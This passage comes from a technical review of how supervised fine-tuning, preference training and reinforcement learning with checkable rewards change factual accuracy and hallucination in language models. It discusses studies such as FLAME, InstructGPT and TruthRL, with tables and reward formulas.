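Becker and colleagues conclude that a higher known share improves factuality. The table supports a narrower conclusion, since only the model trained on entirely known claims did better, and the models trained on half-known and wholly unknown claims scored almost the same. If each unknown fact had a steady effect, as in Gekhman and colleagues' regression, those two scores would have differed as well. The answers in the third set contained fewer claims on average, 12.6 against 16.5 in the first, which may have offset some of the harm.

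Refusals suggest a likely reason for the jump. All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first refused often afterward. In its training data, unfamiliar subjects were usually paired with a refusal and never with an unknown claim. In the other two sets, many unfamiliar subjects were paired with confident answers, which would make unfamiliarity a less reliable cue for refusing. Similarly, when Kang and colleagues assigned "I don't know" to random questions, the model stopped using it selectively.

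The comparison with the original data is harder to reconcile with the paper's explanation. For the model trained on the original responses, in which 79.4% of claims were known, the share of supported claims was 36.0% on biographies and 76.6% on WildHalu. The model trained on no known claims scored higher on both, but its training data also had shorter answers and 302 added refusals. These differences probably affected its scores at least as much as the unknown facts did. Each result also comes from a single training run.

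These comparisons show that some instruction data produce fewer false claims than others. Because none of them includes Qwen3-4B-Base itself, they don't show whether SFT on the original data made the model less factual than its base. Unlike Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, they also don't measure forgetting. A model can make fewer false claims because it has learned to leave out what it doesn't know, whether or not it has forgotten anything.

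### An attempt to reproduce the gains

Amatya, Setty and colleagues tried to reproduce five methods claimed to make models more factual (*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, 2026). They did not include Recall Rewrite. The closest method is FLAME, whose SFT stage uses the base model's own responses as training targets for factual prompts, on the assumption that the model mostly writes facts it learned in pretraining. Becker and colleagues found no benefit from this in their setting.

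Amatya and colleagues first rebuilt FLAME with Llama 2 70B, a real base model. Training on self-generated responses raised the score on 183 biographies by 0.7 points, from 53.9 to 54.6. The original paper reported a gain of 4.8 points, from 44.7 to 49.5. However, Amatya and colleagues had to reconstruct the training data and changed parts of the evaluation.

They then trained all five methods on one model and found that none substantially improved on what they call the "base (untrained)" model. That model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already post-trained. The result therefore shows that these methods add little to a finished assistant, but not whether they would reduce hallucination in a model that has only been pretrained. It is an especially poor test of FLAME's premise, because the self-generated responses came from Llama 2 70B and so reflected that model's knowledge rather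 than the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model's.

Another reproduction shows how far refusals can distort a score. Amatya and colleagues ran the released checkpoint of KnowRL, a reinforcement learning method, on 500 SimpleQA questions. Attempted accuracy, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, much as KnowRL's developers had reported. But the refusal rate rose from 10.2% to 93.0%, and the number of correct answers fell from nine to two.

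The choice of evidence also changed the scores more than the choice of method did. When Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers, and the ranking of the methods changed. Becker and colleagues leave out claims that the evidence neither confirms nor contradicts, so gaps in Wikipedia should affect their biography scores less.

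## Preference training and longer answers

In preference training, the judge may be a person or another model, and few judges check every claim in a long response. If judges tend to choose the more detailed of two responses, training makes the model write in more detail, and some of the added details may be guesses.

### How a preference for detail adds false claims

A reward model turns the judges' choices into scores. It treats the chance that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂, for the same prompt x, as

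σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Reinforcement learning then looks for the model π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. DPO pursues the same objective. The ideal solution is

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

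so, for a given prompt, how far training raises or lowers the probability of a response depends only on its reward. A false claim counts against a response only if it lowers the reward.

Suppose a model can write a biography of a minor composer in 10, 20 or 30 claims. It starts with what it knows best, so its first ten claims are right 90% of the time, the next ten 60%, and the last ten 30%. The last two columns show two possible rewards. One gives a point for every claim, and the other gives a point for each true claim and subtracts a point for each false one.

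| Claims written | True | False | Supported-claim share | Reward for detail | Reward for truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 90% | 10 | 8 |
| 20 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 20 | 10 |
| 30 | 18 | 12 | 60% | 30 | 6 |

The longest biography has twice as many true claims as the shortest but twelve times as many false ones, so its share of supported claims is 30 percentage points lower. The model's knowledge is the same in all three cases. A judge who can't check any claims will prefer the longest biography, one who checks every claim perfectly will prefer the middle one, and one who looks only at the share of supported claims will prefer the shortest.

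Partial checking does not help much. If a judge catches a fraction d of the false claims, takes off a point for each, and gives a point for every other claim, the last ten claims (three true, seven false) add 3 + 7(1 − 2d) points. That total is positive until the judge catches about 71% of the false claims. A learned reward model may do worse than a careful person, since Kang and colleagues showed that it can overrate claims about unfamiliar subjects.

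In this example the model runs out of things it knows well. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) calls this "facts exhaustion" and gives two other possible reasons why longer answers are less accurate. Early mistakes may lead to later ones, or the growing text may make it harder for the model to stay accurate. A reward for length would lower the share of supported claims in all three cases, but the remedies differ. A model that runs out of facts should stop sooner, while one whose early mistakes lead to later ones could still write at length if it got the opening right.

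### InstructGPT

People often cite InstructGPT as proof that RLHF makes hallucination worse. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI made it from the base model GPT-3. OpenAI applied SFT to about 13,000 prompts, trained a reward model on rankings by about 40 contractors, and then used reinforcement learning. Contractors also marked whether responses to customers' requests made up information absent from the text the customer had supplied. The table shows the results for all model sizes combined, from *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, OpenAI's January 2022 post announcing the models.

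| | GPT-3 (base) | After SFT | InstructGPT (after RLHF) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responses with made-up information | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |

RLHF more than doubled the hallucination rate relative to the SFT model, but InstructGPT's rate was still less than half the base model's. The common claim that post-training increases hallucination is therefore true of the RLHF stage but not of post-training as a whole. Ouyang and colleagues report a rate of 21% for InstructGPT, rather than the 17.2% used here. The reason for the difference is unclear, but the three models rank in the same order with either figure.

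These rates measure faithfulness to a supplied text, so they don't show that RLHF made the model less accurate about the world. On TruthfulQA, which tests claims about the world but covers only common misconceptions, the RLHF model scored twice as high as the SFT model.

The base model's 41.4% probably includes many responses that failed to do the task at all. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and GPT-3 replies with a list of similar requests. SFT can correct that without changing what the model knows.

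Longer answers could explain some of the rise from SFT to RLHF, because contractors gave each response a single yes-or-no label. If every claim has a 2% chance of being made up, the chance that a response contains at least one made-up claim is about 8% with four claims and about 17% with nine. These figures happen to be close to the two measured rates, but the chart doesn't show answer lengths, so this is only a possibility.

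The instructions to the contractors also matter. Ouyang and colleagues asked contractors to put helpfulness first when judging answers for training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They also told contractors to reward humility about what can be known, and suspect that this taught InstructGPT to hedge too much. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Preference training can therefore favour less confident answers, depending on what judges are told to value.

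### Following one model through both stages

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, measured factual claims about the world before and after each stage. They started from the base version of Llama 2 70B and fine-tuned it (SFT) on 3,200 prompts with human-written responses, from the same OASST collection that Becker and colleagues later analysed. For DPO, the SFT model wrote several responses to each prompt and scored them on how well they followed the instruction. Because the preferences came from a model, the experiment does not directly show what human judges favour.

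The claim counts below are averages per biography over 183 people. The base model's prompt included five example biographies. Helpfulness is the share of 805 general instructions on which an automatic judge preferred a model's answer to that of the standard SFT + DPO model, which scores 50% by definition.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | True claims | False claims | Supported-claim share | Helpfulness |
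| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 15.3 | 13.5 | 53.1% | – |
| Standard SFT | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% | 27.1% |
| Standard SFT + DPO | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% | 50.0% |
| Factuality-aware SFT | 19.9 | 19.5 | 49.5% | 29.1% |
| Factuality-aware SFT + DPO | 25.9 | 28.5 | 47.9% | 51.2% |
| Meta's Llama 2 Chat | 23.4 | 43.6 | 33.2% | 66.2% |

Standard SFT doubled the average number of false claims per biography, and DPO added eight more. Both stages also added true claims, so the models had not simply become less able to produce facts. After SFT, the average biography had 19.1 more claims, with a net gain of 5.8 true claims, or 30% of the increase. DPO added another 11.7 claims, and true claims again accounted for 30% of the increase. This fits the idea that a model writing a longer answer falls back on facts it knows less well, although the counts don't show which individual claims were new.

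SFT lowered the share of supported claims in biographies by 8.4 points, compared with 2.4 for DPO. The examples in the base model's prompt may have kept its biographies short, which would exaggerate the effect of SFT. The comparison between the SFT and DPO models doesn't have this problem, because neither needed examples.

DPO made answers longer on all four sets of prompts that Lin and colleagues measured. Biographies grew by 22%, answers to the general instructions by 64%, and answers on two other factual test sets, Alpaca Fact and FAVA, by 64% and 69%. Alpaca Fact contains the 241 general instructions that call for factual answers, and FAVA has 141 prompts from several sources.

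The effect on accuracy was less clear on these two sets. On Alpaca Fact, false claims rose from 29.0 to 34.6 per answer, but true claims rose faster, so the share of claims that were supported rose by 3.0 points. On FAVA, the average share per answer fell from 54.4% to 52.9%, but dividing the average number of true claims by the average number of all claims gives a rise from 45% to 51%, because this method gives long answers more weight. The number of false claims rose on all three sets, which supports Lin and colleagues' conclusion that standard preference training produces more false facts, but the share of claims that were false did not rise on every set.

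### Lin and colleagues' changes to each stage

Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in factual accuracy after SFT to facts in the human-written responses that the base model had not learned. Their factuality-aware SFT keeps the human-written responses for prompts such as story requests, but replaces them with the base model's own responses when a prompt calls for facts. For each factual prompt, the base model generates ten responses, given the five most similar prompts and their human-written responses as examples.

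This restored 4.8 of the 8.4 points that biographies had lost in SFT, and helpfulness did not fall. Amatya and colleagues gained far less when they rebuilt this stage. Even in the original experiment, factuality-aware SFT left the model with six more false claims per biography than its base, so unknown facts in the responses explain only part of the increase. The model also wrote more claims per biography than the base model, 39 compared with 29.

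They argue that using a single score for instruction-following in DPO favours long, detailed responses and gives too little weight to truth. They added a second reward model that splits a response into claims, looks up evidence for each and computes the share that is correct. For each factual prompt, they labelled the response with the highest share as preferred and the one with the lowest as rejected. They dropped pairs whose instruction-following scores differed by more than half a point on a five-point scale, which kept the factual pairs from rewarding unhelpful answers. The final DPO run used these pairs together with the standard ones.

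With both changes, the share of supported claims in biographies was 5.6 points higher than after standard training, and helpfulness was about the same. The model also made more true claims and fewer false ones. In an example from Lin and colleagues, the standard model wrote a detailed biography, with many errors, of the little-known actor Marianne McAndrew, and the factuality-aware model wrote a fairly short one.

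On biographies, most of the reduction in false claims came from SFT. After factuality-aware SFT and standard DPO, the model made 28.7 false claims. Adding the factual pairs lowered this only to 28.5, while true claims rose from 24.0 to 25.9. The factual pairs reduced false claims more on Alpaca Fact, from 28.8 to 25.5.

The reward is also sensitive to how the checker works. Lin and colleagues tried to improve it by skipping sentences with nothing to check, such as "Of course." The model that picked out these sentences made mistakes, and false claims per biography rose from 30.3 to 36.8 in a run that started from standard SFT.

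### Changing only what DPO rewards

Lin and colleagues also ran DPO with only the factual pairs, starting from the same standard SFT model as the standard run. Comparing the two runs nearly isolates the effect of the reward, but not completely, because the factual pairs covered only factual prompts. Each cell gives the number of true claims per answer, followed by the number of false claims.

| Test set | Before DPO | DPO for instruction-following | DPO for factual accuracy |
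| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies | 21.1 / 26.8 | 24.6 / 35.0 | 19.8 / 23.9 |
| Alpaca Fact | 16.7 / 29.0 | 22.9 / 34.6 | 17.5 / 19.0 |
| FAVA | 21.2 / 25.8 | 28.1 / 26.8 | 20.0 / 15.9 |

The same algorithm lowered the number of false claims on all three sets when used with the factual reward and raised it on all three with the other reward. On Alpaca Fact and FAVA, the factual reward reduced false claims by more than a third and true claims by at most about one per answer.

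Longer answers did not always contain more errors. After DPO for factual accuracy, answers on Alpaca Fact were 23% longer than before DPO but contained nine fewer claims, and those on FAVA were 21% longer with eleven fewer. The model may have used the extra length for explanation or general remarks, which contain fewer checkable claims. A reward for length encourages false claims only when the model uses the extra length to make claims it is uncertain about.

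Training on factual pairs produced less helpful answers than standard DPO. The automatic judge preferred the model trained on factual pairs to the standard DPO model only 40.8% of the time. It preferred the model before DPO even less often, 27.1% of the time, so rewarding accuracy alone still made the answers more helpful.

### Rewards that check each claim

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had already used DPO with truth as the only criterion. They used short biographies of 355 well-known people and answers about 200 medical conditions. For each prompt they sampled six or ten responses, scored each one for truth, and paired it with every other. Ten responses give 45 pairs, so biographies of the 296 people in the training set yielded up to 13,320 pairs without any human judgement.

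They tried two ways of scoring truth. One was FActScore, and the other used no outside evidence. The second method turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers from a language model, and took the share that agreed with each other as the model's confidence in the claim. This works to the extent that a model's answers are more consistent when they are correct.

At 7 billion parameters, Tian and colleagues' models had a factual error rate 58% lower than Llama 2 Chat's on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. Llama 2 Chat had been through ordinary RLHF, so this compares two kinds of preference training and does not show how either model differs from the base. Tian and colleagues also compared their models with the SFT models they had started from. Only training with FActScore increased the number of true claims and reduced the number of false ones in both subjects. The confidence-based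 version came close, and the other methods they tested improved one number at the expense of the other. They also used FActScore to measure the results, so some of the gain could come from the models learning what FActScore accepts.

A score for a whole response still doesn't identify which claims were wrong. *On-Policy Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation* (Wen, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called RLFH. The model writes a response, and a second model splits it into statements, checks each one against reference documents, and labels it correct, hedged correct, vague, hedged wrong or wrong. Training then applies a positive or negative reward where each statement ends, so one response can be rewarded for some statements and penalized for others.

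A model could avoid all the penalties by refusing to answer or by saying very little. Wen and colleagues therefore added a second reward for informativeness. For each sentence it is

β log(1 + max(ε, Σ g))

where g is a value based on how useful each statement in the sentence is, ε sets a minimum, and β here sets the weight of this reward. If every statement has g = 1 and β = 1, the first statement in a sentence is worth 0.69 and the second adds 0.41, but the tenth adds only 0.10. Packing doubtful details into a sentence therefore brings little extra reward, while each false detail still costs as much as before. Starting a new sentence resets the calculation, so only the penalty for false statements limits the length of the whole answer. RLFH raised FActScore by an average of 17.9% over the starting model across three test sets, and by 2.0% over earlier training methods.

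More recent methods also aim to reward accuracy without rewarding models for saying less. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) notes that training for a higher share of correct claims tends to produce shorter, less detailed answers, as in the table about the composer, so its reward includes detail as well as accuracy. A model could still score well with true statements that have little to do with the question, so the reward also includes relevance. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a factual reward with an ordinary preference model to protect readability, and penalises excessive length.

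*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) uses a simpler rule: a response receives a reward of 1 if retrieved evidence supports everything in it and 0 otherwise. In the composer example, if errors are independent, the ten-claim biography would earn the reward 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰) and the twenty-claim version only 0.2% of the time. The penalty for moving away from the starting model limits the resulting pressure towards short answers. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the probability of every fully supported response to a given prompt by the same factor, so long correct answers don't become less likely relative to short correct ones. The model is pushed towards brevity mainly on subjects where its long answers would contain mistakes. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses this rule and the detail-and-relevance reward as its two main reinforcement-learning baselines.

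### Preferring facts the model cannot supply

These results suggest that the harm comes mainly from what developers reward, since preference training that rewards truth reduces false claims. But training a model to prefer more truthful responses is not enough if it doesn't know the facts in them.

Lin and colleagues showed this in a pilot study with the smaller Llama 2 7B. They gave the base model a search tool, which made its biographies much more accurate, and then trained copies of the base model on these biographies to answer without the tool. For comparison, they trained other copies on biographies the base model had written from memory.

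| Version of Llama 2 7B | True claims | False claims | Supported-claim share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1% |
| Base with search | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4% |
| SFT on the base model's own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9% |
| SFT on biographies written with search | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7% |
| DPO on its own biographies, ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6% |
| DPO preferring biographies written with search | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5% |

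The last model learned to prefer biographies that were more accurate than its own, and made far more false claims as a result. A preference for length is unlikely to be the cause, because the biographies written with search had slightly fewer claims than the base model's, at least for the people in the test set. More likely, the preferred biographies contained details the model could not recall, so it could learn to include such details but not to get them right. SFT on the same biographies did much less damage, which suggests that DPO can amplify the problem Schulman described in SFT.

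Ranking the model's own biographies avoids this, because the preferred response contains only what the model can already write. In a direct comparison with the base model, DPO on these rankings led to more true claims and fewer false ones. The share of supported claims rose by only 2.5 points, however, on 183 biographies, and FActScore was both the reward and the test.

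## Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

A judge in preference training may overlook a false claim. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses an automatic check to compare the final answer with a known solution, and gives no reward for a wrong answer. Experiments have found mixed effects on hallucination. Some models recall more facts after RLVR, and some become more likely to answer questions they should decline.

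### Gains in recall

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, trained three small models by reinforcement learning on factual questions alone. The prompt asked for a single short answer with no written reasoning. A correct answer received a reward of 1, and anything else received 0. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, graded the answers, because exact matching would have rejected correct answers that were worded differently.

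Their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. The advantage of answer i, which earned reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Yang and colleagues used groups of five answers. If one is right, it has an advantage of 2 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.5. If all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

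The table gives accuracy in percent before and after reinforcement learning, with separate training for each set of questions.

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.54 → 69.89 | 30.15 → 46.39 | 23.52 → 31.44 | 5.43 → 4.74 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 54.86 → 65.85 | 22.79 → 36.91 | 21.07 → 27.48 | 3.56 → 4.33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.39 → 59.94 | 21.42 → 34.12 | 16.96 → 22.27 | 4.15 → 3.88 |

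Yang and colleagues label the starting models "Base", but all three are instruction-tuned assistants. The gains are therefore relative to a finished assistant, and could in principle come entirely from recovering facts that earlier post-training had made harder to produce. Yao and colleagues, in their study of reasoning models, tested two of the real base models on TriviaQA, which allows a rough comparison. Llama 3.1 8B scored 63.2% and Qwen2.5 7B scored 54.5%, 5 to 7 points below the versions trained by reinforcement learning. The prompts, graders and question sets differed, so this is only weak evidence that the training raised recall above the base model's level.

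The controls against memorisation are good. Yang and colleagues removed every test question that asked for the same fact as a training question, which cut the Natural Questions test set from 3,610 to 3,300. Training on one dataset also raised accuracy on the others, except SimpleQA. Other methods were less effective with the same training questions. On Natural Questions, Llama scored 29.45% after SFT, 30.48% after DPO, and 36.70% after rejection fine-tuning, in which the model repeatedly samples answers and trains on its own correct ones. The effect also appeared in a larger model, Qwen2.5 72B, which rose from 34.64% to 49.61%.

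The grader may have inflated the gains. Human annotators checked 100 outputs from before training and 100 from after. The grader accepted no wrong answers, but it rejected 11 of the 56 correct ones from before training and 5 of the 64 from after. On this small sample, accuracy rose by 14 points according to the grader and by 8 according to the annotators. The grader also has no category for refusals, so the scores can't show how many of the remaining failures were false statements.

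Llama's score on SimpleQA fell by about 15 questions out of 2,192, about one standard error, and OLMo's rose by slightly more. The safer reading is that neither model changed. Yang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of rewards. If a model has a 5% chance of being right on each attempt, 77% of its groups of five attempts contain no correct answer, and it learns nothing from them.

### Where the extra answers come from

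To find out whether the models had learned new facts, Yang and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each test question before training, then looked at the questions on which the model's most probable answer had been wrong. On Natural Questions, training corrected about 52% of these errors when the right answer had appeared in 9 to 16 of the samples, and about 84% when it had appeared in 65 or more.

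Training also corrected 6% to 13% of the questions whose right answer had never appeared in 128 attempts. The model may already have contained those facts, because an answer it produces once in a hundred attempts on average has a 28% chance of not appearing in 128.

Results from larger samples support the same conclusion. With one or two samples per question, the trained models found the right answer about as often as the original models did with 16 or 32. When both drew 256 samples, the difference almost disappeared. Reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more likely to produce right answers that they could already produce occasionally. Khalil and Mourad observed the opposite in Gemma 3, where instruction tuning made the model rarely produce facts that it could still recover.

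For many questions, reinforcement learning must have changed which answer the models gave most often, rather than only making the existing one more frequent. Taking a majority vote over 32 answers from the original models hardly improved accuracy, because their most frequent answer was often wrong.

The most useful training questions were those whose right answer had not appeared in any of 128 samples. Training on these alone produced 83% of the gain from the full data, while the same number of questions that the models usually got right produced only 31%. Yet the questions with no correct samples come close to Gekhman and colleagues' Unknown grade, which did the most damage in SFT. The effects differ because SFT takes the answer from the training data, whereas reinforcement learning can only reward a correct answer that the model has produced itself, so a fact missing from the weights usually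 has no effect.

### Searching through stored knowledge

Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, attribute similar gains to better search of the model's stored knowledge. In one example, models had to identify code 57.95 in a system of medical procedure codes. Instruction-tuned models often guessed immediately, while reasoning models worked down from the chapter to the range of codes and then to the procedure, the replacement of a urinary catheter.

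On multiple-choice questions about medical codes, DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 scored 77.8% and its assistant V3 scored 54.1%. When the prompt told both models to work through the hierarchy, R1 scored 79.2% and V3 scored 71.7%. V3 evidently had much of the knowledge but didn't retrieve it without this prompt. The hierarchical prompt also narrowed the gap for a true base model, Qwen2.5-32B. When asked directly, it scored 22.1%, 26 points below a reasoning model from the same family. With the hierarchical prompt, it was only 10 points below.

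Released models differ in more than reinforcement learning, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, so they also ran a controlled experiment. They collected PopQA facts that Qwen3-8B-Instruct had failed to give in three attempts, and counted how often each subject and answer occur together in a large body of text. They trained on pairs that never occur together, which the model had probably not seen, and tested on pairs that often do, with no relation appearing in both sets. Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on the test facts from 0% to 10.1%, while SFT on the same training facts raised it to 0.96%. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy reached 7.05% with reinforcement learning and 0.64% with SFT. Because the test set contains only facts that the model had failed to give, the experiment does not measure whether training made the model lose facts it could previously give.

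Most of GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning on a fixed set of answers came from using fresh samples. Fine-tuning on correct answers the model generated once, at the start, reached 2.40%. Generating new answers for every batch and training on the correct ones reached 9.62%, close enough to GRPO's 10.1% that chance could explain the gap. Training the model to make wrong answers less likely therefore added little. Yang and colleagues concluded that training against wrong answers mattered a good deal, because rejection fine-tuning did much worse than GRPO in their tests. But they generated new answers only once per pass through the data, so their models trained on older samples.

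Yang and colleagues' models wrote no steps, so search through written steps cannot explain their results. The two studies may have found different ways to reach the same stored facts, one by making the right answer more probable immediately and the other by having the model recall related facts until the answer becomes easy to produce.

### Answers to questions that have none

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied refusals instead. They trained four models by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, then gave them unanswerable questions. Two of the four, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, were true base models before this training. One test set contained competition problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had altered, for example by removing a condition needed for a unique solution. Another contained school-level word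 problems, and a third contained factual questions such as where all aliens are located. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

Refusal rates fell for every model on every set. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the word problems before reinforcement learning and 8% afterwards. Shi and colleagues report relative falls of more than 80%, but average refusal rates before training were only between 0% and about 20%, so the models were already answering most questions that have no answer.

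They then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded the model for declining those. The table compares refusal rates after ordinary reinforcement learning with rates after training on the mixture.

| Starting model | Word problems | Factual questions | Altered competition problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 1% → 73% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (base) | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 0% → 1% |
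| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 2% → 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 0% → 75% |

In three of the models, the mixture raised refusals far above their starting level. The small mathematics model hardly changed on the mathematical sets until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training data. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by 5 points or less, though it fell by as much as 10 points on one set of 40 competition problems.

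Inventing a solution to a broken mathematics problem is different from stating a false fact from memory. The factual set is closer to a test of the latter, but every question in it is unanswerable, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. Shi and colleagues measured accuracy on answerable questions for mathematics only. The 99% refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct could therefore reflect an ability to recognise unanswerable questions or a general reluctance to answer anything outside mathematics.

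Their reward makes the second possibility a real concern. Declining earns 1 if the question has no answer and 0 if it has one. Let v be the chance that the question has no answer and q the chance that the model's answer would be right. Declining earns v on average and answering earns q, so declining earns more whenever v is larger than q. If a model assigns a 10% chance to an obscure question being unanswerable and a 5% chance to its own guess being right, declining has the higher average reward. Declining such questions reduces false statements, but it also removes the 5% of guesses that would have been right.

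### When guessing pays

The rise in recall and the fall in refusals can both come from the same reward. The 60% threshold in Kang and colleagues' experiment is one case of a general rule. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs c. An answer that is right with probability q earns on average

q − c(1 − q)

which is greater than zero when

q > c / (1 + c)

Suppose a model scores 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −c for a wrong answer. If c is 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks create the same incentive to guess when they give no credit for abstaining. With c = 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and with c = 3, only when it is more than 75% likely. A guess with a 60% chance of being right therefore scores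 0.2 on average when c = 1, but −0.6 when c = 3.

In GRPO with c = 0, a refusal and a wrong answer both get zero reward, so both have a negative advantage whenever an answer in the group is correct. The training step then makes the correct answer more likely, which improves recall, and makes "I don't know" less likely. When no answer in the group is correct, every advantage is zero, so the step doesn't reinforce refusals even though refusing was the best response to that question.

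### A reward with three values

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives refusals and wrong answers different rewards. A correct answer earns +1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, which is the c = 1 rule. In GRPO, a refusal has a positive advantage whenever the wrong answers in its group outnumber the correct ones. If a group has one correct answer, three wrong ones and a refusal, the mean reward is −0.4, so training favours the refusal. If it has three correct answers, one wrong one and a refusal, the mean is +0.4, so training discourages the refusal.

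For comparison, they trained the same models with a two-valued reward that gives −1 to both refusals and wrong answers. The paper's best-known result, a fall in wrong answers from 43.5% to 19.4%, comes from tests in which the model could read retrieved documents. The table below covers only answers from memory, averaged over four question sets. The last two columns are calculated from the reported shares of correct and wrong answers.

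| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Attempted accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama, two-valued reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Llama, three-valued reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, before training | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen, two-valued reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
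| Qwen, three-valued reward | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

With the binary reward, the same models gave more correct answers and more false ones. Llama's refusal rate fell from 14.8% to zero, while its correct answers rose by 4.6 points and its wrong answers by 10.2. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted hardly changed. A higher score after reinforcement learning can therefore come from answering more often, without any improvement in recall.

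The three-valued reward cut wrong answers by more than half for Llama and by almost four fifths for Qwen, while correct answers fell by 1.1 points for Llama and 4.1 for Qwen. Supervised training to say "I don't know" also reduced wrong answers, but it reduced correct answers considerably more than the three-valued reward did. On Natural Questions, the three-valued reward lowered Llama's wrong answers from 49.2% to 30.9% and left its correct answers almost unchanged, at 43.8% compared with 43.9% before.

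Llama's starting score there, 44%, is well above the 30.15% it started from in Yang and colleagues' experiment, and not far below the 46.39% it reached after training. The graders and prompts differed, so the numbers don't match exactly. But since the model could already answer 44% of the questions under other conditions, it may have had less to gain from reinforcement learning than the rise from 30% to 46% suggests.

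The trained models don't follow the 50% rule exactly. All the training used one question set. On the hardest of the other sets, which requires combining several facts, Llama answered 8.2% of the questions correctly and 16.0% incorrectly, so it should have declined more of them.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining in a setup with retrieved documents. At a reward of −0.5, answering had a higher expected reward than declining if the chance of being right was above 25%, and Llama declined 15.4% of the questions and got 26.9% wrong. At 0, where the threshold was 50%, it declined 24.0% and got 19.4% wrong. At +0.5, where the threshold was 75%, it declined 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong. These changes go in the direction the formula predicts and are evidence that developers can choose how cautious a model becomes. However, every run started from an instruction-tuned assistant, so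 none shows the change from a base model.

### Two studies of reasoning models

Developers rarely train commercial reasoning models on factual questions alone. They use reinforcement learning mainly for mathematics, code and logic, often after SFT on long worked solutions. Some smaller models get no reinforcement learning and train only on a stronger model's written reasoning, a form of SFT called distillation. Yao and colleagues compared all these training methods. The table gives accuracy in percent for the comparison model and then for the reasoning model.

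| Route and reasoning model | Comparison model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **SFT and reinforcement learning** | | | |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3, an assistant | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Same weights, reasoning off | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| GLM-4-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B, an assistant | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Its base model | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
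| **Reinforcement learning alone** | | | |
| MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | Its base model | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| DeepMath-Zero | Its base model | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Its base model | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| **Distillation** | | | |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Its base model | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Its base model | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Its base model | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
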